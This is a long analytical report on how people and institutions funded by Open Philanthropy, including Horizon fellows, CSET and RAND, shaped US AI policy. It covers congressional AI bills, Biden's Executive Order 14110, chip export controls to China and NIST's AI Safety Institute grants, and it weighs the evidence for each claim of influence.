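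| Office | What Politico reported | What the office said |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI fellow, photographed at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI fellow, photographed at the same forum | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity fellow | The fellow has little to do with AI policy and mainly supports Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
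| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI | Declined to say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, since hired full time | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including innovation and fairness |

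Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be "taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was photographs showing two fellows in the room with senators and the heads of technology companies, and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation and educating members as part of the work prospective fellows would do. He did not identify any clause, amendment or memo that a fellow had written.

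The inference is still reasonable in general, because congressional aides draft bills and an office with a full-time AI specialist would be foolish to keep that person away from AI bills. It is much weaker as a claim about any particular bill. The caution disappeared as the story spread. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy".

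### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton, who directed work on congressional oversight at the watchdog group POGO, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress to write rules for the industry.

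That description fits fellows paid by AI companies better than it fits Horizon's. Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, but the case that he funded AI policy work to enrich himself is weak. But Stretton's general principle does not depend on profit. Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and it was paying for people who advised senators on AI. The principle is so strict that it also applies to POGO, which places fellows in Congress and has opinions about how Congress should oversee the government.

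Whether a Horizon fellow breaks the Senate's rule against work related to a funder's interests depends on who counts as the funder. If it is Horizon, which says it takes no policy positions, the rule hardly restricts the fellow. If it is Open Philanthropy, the rule would cover work on AI policy, which is one of its interests. Levine stressed the separation between the two organisations to reassure critics, but that separation also makes the Senate's main safeguard less likely to apply.

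David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of any intermediary. He thought it looked like an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked how people would react if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had a seemingly independent foundation pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

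Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of all 15 fellows in the first cohort, so the charge of concealment doesn't fit that cohort well. Politico found several later placements on Horizon's own website. A voter who looked only at a Senate disclosure form, which has to name Horizon but not its funders, would have found it harder to trace the link to Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot also left the funding less clear when he declined to tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

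Zwetsloot and Levine both noted that other organisations fund technology fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They were right that the practice is ordinary, but both programmes have financial ties to Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's grant-making, records gifts of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

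### Whether fellows crowd out other concerns

Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared that attention to human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress might not manage both because lawmakers give a technology their attention only briefly, so advocates may get only one chance at a law. If the available staff care mostly about catastrophe, Congress will use that chance on catastrophe. Even a sincere fellow with no conflict of interest could have this effect.

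Politico returned to the subject in December 2023 with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which drew on more than half a dozen sceptical researchers. One, speaking anonymously, said constant repetition was leading policymakers to treat existential risk as a given. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said few of the people who came to him about AI asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

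The article's most specific account of pressure came from outside Congress. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors there pushed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first such grant, in 2016. Connell was describing a research institute and Lieu was describing lobbyists, and none of the critics described a Horizon fellow changing what a congressional office worked on.

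Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that an interest in catastrophes did not mean dismissing other research. He noted that people had called the organisation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID-19. RAND's spokesman had similarly said in October that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Neither man addressed the main step in Venkatasubramanian's argument, the claim that Congress has a short attention span.

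Rounds's views show how hard it is to detect a fellow's influence. By December his office had two AI staff members funded by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. He told reporters that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him awake, a fear Open Philanthropy had done much to promote. His staff may have taught him this fear, or he may have hired them because he already had it. He also said he would not significantly slow American AI companies while Chinese firms raced ahead, which is close to the opposite of what many in the network wanted.

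Congress's legislation since then does not support the fear of crowding out. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of federal AI legislation, dated 16 June 2026, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which addresses a present harm. It makes publishing non-consensual sexual images a crime, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Other bills on bias or privacy might have advanced with different congressional staff, but most AI bills of every kind had failed to become law.

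### Whether the programme selects for belief

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. According to the same document, the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

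The two statements are compatible if "interests" means subjects a person wants to work on. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it is small. But most people who spend years on such a subject do so because they think it matters, so preferring interested applicants is likely to favour people who take the risk seriously, even if no interviewer asks what they believe. The document is good evidence that the founders hoped to attract people with Open Philanthropy's priorities, but it doesn't show that they rejected anyone who lacked them.

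Where Horizon advertises has a similar effect. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks". Readers of that site are far more likely than computer scientists in general to worry about AI catastrophe. The careers offices of Binghamton and Rutgers, two public universities with no special link to the movement, have also circulated Horizon's notices, so the applicant pool is wider than the one listing suggests.

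Some fellows disagree with the funder. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views. The source was friendly to Horizon, but the newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. A strict test of belief would have excluded them. The essays don't show how common these opinions are among the fellows, and Horizon has published no survey comparing the views of accepted and rejected applicants.

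The choice of subject probably matters more than any screening. The first cohort worked on AI or biosecurity policy because Open Philanthropy wanted to support those fields. A programme that sent 15 experts on housing or tax to Washington would have drawn attention to those subjects instead, whatever those experts believed.

### The Blumenthal and Hawley licensing plan

Of the policies that critics attributed to the network, the licensing plan most clearly matched an office with a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. The fellow's last job therefore raises at least as serious a question as the source of the fellow's salary. Someone who has just left a company may still have friends there, have a financial stake in it or hope to return, and Politico did not report whether any of these applied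 to the fellow.

Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, but said that the senator put consumers' interests ahead of industry's. Even if the fellow did help, Blumenthal could easily have got the idea elsewhere. Altman had already argued for it in public, a researcher at RAND had circulated a proposal among congressional staff in April, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, also favoured it. Politico did not report a Horizon fellow in the office of Hawley, who put his name to the same plan.

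The plan did not become law, even though a fellow worked in a sponsor's office and OpenAI's chief executive and individual think tank researchers supported licensing. Almost three years after the two senators announced their framework, Steptoe's June 2026 list of enacted legislation included no licensing system for advanced AI.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The other policy is export controls on advanced computer chips. Many effective altruists favour strict controls on sales to China because they fear its military use of AI and its weak research safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected this position to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow.

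In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that American customers could buy the most advanced chips before foreign customers. According to the article, the fellow was in Banks's office earlier, when Banks's staff worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, to draft letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The article doesn't establish that the fellow was still there when the staff wrote the bill, and Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

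People had many other reasons to support the bill. The Washington Examiner itself noted that national security hawks also support export controls. When Banks introduced a separate version on 6 November 2025, his original co-sponsors included Warren, Schumer and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025). Banks and Warren made arguments unrelated to the dangers of advanced AI. Banks presented the bill as serving American buyers before "adversaries overseas", and Warren spoke of small businesses waiting behind Chinese technology giants for chips.

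The bill got further than the licensing plan. The Senate adopted it as an amendment, as Warren announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage of Landmark Bipartisan GAIN AI Act*, and included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Steptoe's list of enacted AI laws the following June did not include it.

Horizon's own profiles of former fellows contain better evidence of work on export controls. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spent part of the fellowship "supporting export controls". Another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the controls, researched whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both then received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows have worked on policies the network cares about, but not that those policies would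 have been different without the fellows.

Proof of a fellow's contribution would probably have to come from drafts, emails or colleagues' recollections. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have exposed some of the arrangements in the executive branch, but the Act does not cover Congress, so an office can usually keep a fellow's contribution private by saying nothing.

### How many fellows, for which party, and what they do next

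In a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training and placing another 35 that year. Some time after August 2025, the Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Those 15 were fewer than a fifth of all placements to date.

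The party balance is good evidence that Horizon is not partisan and that politicians on both sides find its fellows useful. It is weak evidence of what the fellows think about AI, because concern about catastrophe does not divide Congress neatly by party. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Maggie Hassan both said they were more worried about AI's dangers than encouraged by its benefits.

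The figures reported for Horizon fellows' later careers are high but loosely defined. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, states that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's notice for the 2026 cohort also put the figure at 100 per cent, but counted fellows who went to graduate school. Its notice for the 2027 cohort put the figure at "over 90%" in policy and government. All three figures include fellows at think tanks, so they do not show what share remain in government.

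Whether a fellow moves to a government job or to a think tank funded by the same donors matters for the charge of outside influence. When the Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full time, it took over the salary, and Horizon lost whatever influence the pay had given it. The committee had also been able to judge the fellow's work before spending its own money. But the donor had paid for that trial period, which gave its candidate an advantage over outside applicants. A fellow who moves to one of the think tanks remains dependent on the network.

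### Who pays for Horizon now

Zwetsloot told Politico in October 2023 that Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy. Tax filings suggest that Horizon at first depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11,837,990, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $100,000. Together these gifts equal the $11,937,990 in revenue that Horizon reported for 2022. Gass signed that year's return a month before Politico's article appeared.

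Horizon's later income is harder to trace. Grantable lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 organisations between 2022 and 2024. About $17.7 million (59 per cent) came through sponsors of donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give money to a sponsoring charity and later recommend which organisations should receive it. The sponsor is legally the giver, and its tax return lists Horizon as a recipient but not the person who recommended the grant. The public version of Horizon's return also leaves out its donors' names.

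The largest of these gifts were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. In 2024 alone, donor-advised funds supplied about 97 per cent of the listed money, and neither Good Ventures nor the Open Philanthropy Action Fund appears. Horizon may have found many new supporters, as it implied when it told the Washington Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum". The people behind those two funders may also have given by another route, or a few wealthy donors with similar views may have replaced them.

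These percentages are approximate. The listed grants add up to slightly more than the $29.4 million in total revenue Horizon reported for the three years, and Grantable dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023 although it matches Horizon's income for 2022. The filings show that Horizon held $20 million in assets at the end of 2024, nearly four times what it spent that year, so no single donor could quickly shut it down by withdrawing support.

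## Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and RAND in the Biden White House's AI policy

Neither the licensing plan nor the GAIN AI Act had become law by mid-2026. In the executive branch, people with ties to Open Philanthropy worked on two policies that did take effect: the Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They had published many of their ideas before taking office, so it is easier to compare what they wanted with what the government did.

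### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny worked in government before Open Philanthropy funded him. The House Science Committee's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists jobs at Oxford University and the World Bank, then as director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. In 2019 he founded CSET at Georgetown with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

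In 2020 three CSET scholars published arguments that anticipated later government policy. In February Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April Saif Khan co-wrote a paper that favoured controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China reliant on democracies for the best chips. In August Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, argued that computing power was a key input to AI and that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to it. All three and Matheny later worked in the Biden White House, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

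Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he led policy on technology and national security. He held posts at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. While there, he hired Buchanan, who had worked under him at CSET, to help write the administration's AI policies. Matheny left to run RAND in July 2022. Buchanan stayed on, became a special adviser on AI and later took a professorship at Johns Hopkins University.

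### How Buchanan's assignment worked

Buchanan joined the White House on an IPA assignment, under which Georgetown paid him and the government reimbursed the university every month. Documents that the Washington Examiner reported on in April 2026 show that this arrangement covered his benefits as well as his salary.

Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work, and Georgetown only advanced the money for a few weeks. Horizon, by contrast, pays for its fellows in Senate offices. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, so it had probably paid for much of the research that made Buchanan a candidate. But it didn't pay his government salary, so it couldn't threaten to withdraw it. Its remaining leverage over him was indirect, because he had a job to return to at Georgetown, where CSET depended on Open Philanthropy's funding.

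Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. His account oversimplifies the Act's purpose, which was mainly to help state and local governments. The newspaper reported nothing that contradicts him on pay or supervision.

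The way Matheny chose Buchanan is a better reason for concern. Agencies don't have to advertise IPA posts, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention any other candidates. White House officials often recruit former colleagues they trust, and Buchanan was well qualified. But CSET's founder had picked him, so his presence in the White House shouldn't be counted as a separate judgement that CSET's ideas were sound.

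### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy resumed its support for Matheny less than a year after he left government. He used its $5.5 million gift of April 2023 to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that it was impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, recommended the gift.

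Politico put the May 2023 biosecurity gift at $10 million, while an Open Philanthropy page lists a biosecurity gift to RAND of $14 million. RAND received another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of Biden's executive order. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided this money among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and the research fund. A later $6 million gift went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, was directing that centre when he testified to the Senate in September 2023.

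RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that it had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He said the gifts did not affect its recommendations about long-term dangers from AI. Such guidelines can stop a donor from changing a study's conclusion, but the gifts still determined how much RAND could study AI and how many people it could train. The gifts also let Matheny choose the projects. Open Philanthropy knew his views well, so it had little need to give him instructions.

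By September 2023, Matheny was also one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose and remove some of the company's directors. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that his term ran until the end of 2023. He therefore had a formal role in governing Anthropic while RAND was advising the White House on an order that would apply to the company.

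### RAND and Executive Order 14110

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The licences would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the proposal was unfinished.

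Politico noted that the $5.5 million gift to RAND came in the same month. The proposal was detailed and had reached 40 staff by 19 April, so work on it probably began before the money arrived. The timing therefore suggests that Alstott and the donor already agreed. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a draft ready for 40 people who write laws was also ready for critics to read. RAND's public reputation for impartial analysis could also lend credibility to a document that RAND had not issued.

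Matheny publicly presented his own proposals to the House Science Committee on 22 June, as recorded in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said companies should report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". They should also assess risks before training very large models and test the models before release. He proposed that cloud computing firms with federal contracts check the identity of customers who train large models. Politico reported that he also recommended licensing to the committee, though his opening statement did not mention it.

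In October Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the next week, according to the Washington Examiner. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. "Informed" could describe anything from a briefing officials read to text they copied, and the head of a think tank has reason to tell his staff that their work matters. In a letter to RAND released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a December Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4. RAND's spokesman had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

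Section 4 dealt with safety and security. Much of the rest of the order covered civil rights, workers, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The table compares the main requirements of Section 4 with what RAND's people had proposed or studied.

| What the order did | RAND's earlier work | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and very large computing clusters | Matheny proposed both kinds of report, with the same figure | Very close |
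| Told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud firms would report foreign customers who train certain large models | Matheny proposed checks on all customers who train large models | Same aim, narrower reach |
| Required developers to report the results of safety tests | Matheny proposed testing before release | Partial, since the order did not make release depend on the results |
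| Required developers to report how they protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model | RAND researchers studied how to secure weights | Weak, since companies had already promised the White House to protect them |
| Created no licensing system | Alstott proposed licensing, and Politico reported that Matheny did too | None |

The reporting threshold is the provision that most plausibly came from RAND. The same number appeared in testimony four months earlier, which is good evidence of a connection, though RAND and the White House could both have taken it from other researchers. Outsiders cannot tell which side wrote the wording without seeing the drafts.

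The provision on model weights probably didn't come from RAND, although it looks like RAND's work. Sella Nevo, who ran a small RAND centre and co-wrote its report on securing weights, told VentureBeat that leading AI companies had accepted the idea in voluntary commitments to the White House months before his report. He said his centre had not worked on the order or known about it, though its research might have had an indirect influence on other parts. Nevo also objected to the suggestion that RAND had done something improper, saying that supplying policymakers with research was what it had done for decades.

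That is a fair defence of giving advice. Officials would have had a clearer view of the advice if RAND had published Alstott's proposal and any text it sent to the White House.

Biden also had his own reasons to act. He and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Bruce Reed, a veteran Democratic policy adviser, in charge of AI strategy. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was already worried by the spring of 2023, when he invited the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and two colleagues to the White House. RAND could help turn that concern into specific rules, but it didn't have to persuade Biden's staff that action was needed.

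Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) listed the reversal of Biden's "harmful" AI policies among Trump's achievements.

### Three explanations for the network's role

Showing that Open Philanthropy directed policy through people it had funded would require evidence of an instruction from the donor, a condition attached to a grant, or an official who changed position after receiving money. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported any of these. Buchanan's own account suggests that his views had other sources. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he became interested in AI around 2014 or 2015, before CSET existed. He formed his conviction about computing power between 2018 and 2020, when researchers found that language models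 improve predictably as developers train them with more of it. He spent part of that period at CSET, so his recollection can't entirely rule out the donor's influence.

Another explanation is that Open Philanthropy amplified people who already agreed with it. Supporting this would require evidence that its money gave them more influence than they would otherwise have had. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that CSET and the congressional AI commission were the two most influential outside institutions working on chip policy. CSET could hardly have existed at that size without Open Philanthropy. The money mattered less to Matheny's own career, since he had run an intelligence research agency and joined the commission before he founded CSET, but it probably mattered more to the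 scholars he hired.

The government may also have needed experts who were scarce. The best evidence would be a record of what skills the White House asked for, whom it considered and why it rejected the others, but no such record is public for Buchanan's post. There is good general evidence of scarcity, however. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* recalled that in 2022 people inside the AI laboratories believed that more computing power would keep improving the models, but many outsiders did not. Nevo similarly said that anyone who had worked on AI safety for long had probably met effective altruists, because they had been one of the main groups interested in the subject.

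The scarcity and amplification explanations can both be true, as they were when the UK Taskforce hired from a field that philanthropists had paid to build. A government may hire the best people available, and they may still push policy in a direction that other experts would not have chosen.

### Chip export controls as a test

Chip export controls offer a way to estimate how much difference the network made, because many officials with no known tie to it wanted to restrict China's access to technology. Trump's first administration had already started doing so. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, which required American firms to get a licence to supply it. Companies avoided the rule by arguing that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the Commerce Department stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei by using the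 foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the administration pressed the Netherlands to limit exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Concern about China's military, human rights and unfair competition was reason enough for all of this, as WIRED observed, so none of it depended on a belief that AI would soon become extremely powerful. The congressional AI commission recommended coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, but its support is not fully independent evidence because Matheny was a member.

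Under Biden, the CSET alumni first focused on chipmaking equipment, as Khan had recommended, and then argued for a ban on the chips themselves. The rule of 7 October 2022 went well beyond earlier actions against individual companies, barring sales to China of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips and many advanced chipmaking tools. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell China AI chips at all.

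Officials had different reasons for supporting the rule. Some told WIRED that they were thinking explicitly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all intellectual tasks. Others worried about automated hacking or biological weapons, and some pointed to a Chinese supercomputer used to develop hypersonic missiles. Buchanan has argued that the controls made sense without any assumption about general intelligence, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons research and codebreaking.

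He is right that several justifications would each have been enough for the rule, but its breadth owed a good deal to one of them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who said "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The article itself argues that looser controls may be reasonable if AI progress levels off. A government that expected slower progress might have kept the rules on particular Chinese companies and still let Nvidia sell to everyone else.

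The CSET alumni could not impose the controls on their own. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, but he needed the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Buchanan recalled that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" when few people in government cared about AI. Biden asked for narrow controls on chips, though he told his staff to "go for the jugular" in the wider technological competition with China.

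The Commerce Department wanted narrower rules than the White House did, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". When officials revised the controls in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one the company had designed to stay just inside the 2022 limits. The other three departments and the White House refused. This dispute is some of the best evidence that people outside the network reached a similar conclusion, since those three departments had their own specialists and had heard the case for a weaker rule.

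Support also came from Congress and abroad. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review in 2023 that criticised the Commerce Department's export control bureau for putting companies' interests ahead of security. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own chipmaking equipment. Their agreement is weaker evidence of support, because Washington pressed them hard and many analysts thought they had joined reluctantly.

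The United States would therefore probably have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking in the early 2020s without Open Philanthropy, but it is much less likely that it would have cut off China's access to the best AI chips in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The people who pressed for that step had developed the case for it at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and hardly anyone else in government was pressing for it. This supports amplification and scarcity together, and doesn't require the donor to have directed anyone.

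The theory that the controls served Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is weaker. Anthropic had not released a product when the 2022 rule appeared. In 2025 the company urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, and Chhabra now leads Anthropic's national security policy. His move raises the usual questions about officials who join companies with an interest in their policies, but it is poor evidence of why he supported chip controls in 2020.

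### Which chip controls survived

Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025) reported that Trump scrapped the global system Biden's officials had rushed out in their last days, which set conditions for selling AI chips to most of the world. He did not repeal the China rule of October 2022. According to WIRED, most of Biden's semiconductor controls, which officials had tightened in 2023 and 2024, were still in place in August 2025. The Washington Examiner's statement that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" is therefore too broad.

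Trump's policy on individual chips was less consistent. Early in 2025 he restricted Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that Biden had allowed the company to sell to China. Trump agreed to license sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him. But on 29 August his administration tightened the rules on shipping chipmaking equipment to the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix.

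Officials from Trump's first term and other security experts called the H20 decision a "strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Their objection is evidence that support for chip controls extended well beyond Biden's staff and Open Philanthropy's grantees.

In June 2026 Lutnick applied export controls to Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that this effectively created a licensing regime, which could eventually extend to other AI companies. The regime was close to the licensing that Alstott had proposed privately in 2023, but it came from the administration that had revoked Biden's order, and it applied first to the company that critics had expected licensing to protect.

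## The US AI Safety Institute's outside research awards and the appointment of Paul Christiano

Biden's executive order gave much of its technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In November 2023 the department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do that work. NIST had about 3,400 staff but little spare money, so it looked outside the agency for researchers and for someone to run its tests of AI models. Its reported choices for both came from the AI safety network, and critics complained that officials had chosen too quickly and out of public view.

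### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Three were Republicans (the chairman, Frank Lucas, with Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee). They supported NIST's work on AI but doubted the quality of the research it was about to fund. They wrote that findings in the AI safety community were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision in response to expert criticism. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) also quotes their complaint that researchers disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions.

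If researchers mostly cite and review one another, many papers can reach the same conclusion from very few observations. A standards agency that paid the same researchers and adopted their tests would then lend government authority to claims that nobody outside the group had checked. The six members wanted NIST to hold the recipients of its money to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

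They also thought NIST was moving too fast. They wrote that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". But Biden's order had set NIST deadlines, including 270 days for important guidance, so Locascio could hardly satisfy both the president and the committee.

The other complaint was about how NIST was choosing whom to fund. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told Politico that NIST staff had briefed committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order. They said the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition, public posting or notice of funding. NIST then did not mention these plans at a public listening session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Three days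 is too short to survey a field, so NIST had probably settled on the two groups while the White House was still drafting the order.

### How RAND came into the story

The body of the letter does not name RAND or effective altruism. RAND appears only in a footnote, which cites its report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Politico cited two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, who said RAND was one of the two groups NIST had chosen. They also said committee members and staff were concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing attention to existential risk. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny RAND's involvement and did not identify the second group. Lofgren's spokesperson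 declined to comment, RAND did not reply, and NIST would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND at the briefing.

The sources were probably right about the award, since the committee singled out a RAND study in a letter about planned grants. Their account of the committee's motives is less certain, because the members signed a complaint about peer review and competition that they could have made about any favoured grantee.

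Later accounts blurred this difference. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* described the letter without mentioning RAND or effective altruism. But in February 2024, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the lawmakers themselves "said they were particularly concerned" about a partnership with RAND. Two months earlier, anonymous sources had attributed that concern to them.

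Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited the letter in advice to NIST that month. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) said the letter had noted that AI safety methods "lack scientific validity", and urged NIST to build methods that protect people's rights. The six members had written more cautiously that findings were "often" self-referential. Their letter is good evidence that senior politicians in both parties doubted the quality of AI safety research, but not that they objected to effective altruism.

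An award to RAND would have raised a problem however good its research was, because NIST would have been paying RAND to help with duties created by an order for which RAND staff had reportedly supplied drafts. NIST could have replied that few organisations had studied whether language models might help someone make a biological weapon. An open competition would have tested that argument, because any rivals would have applied.

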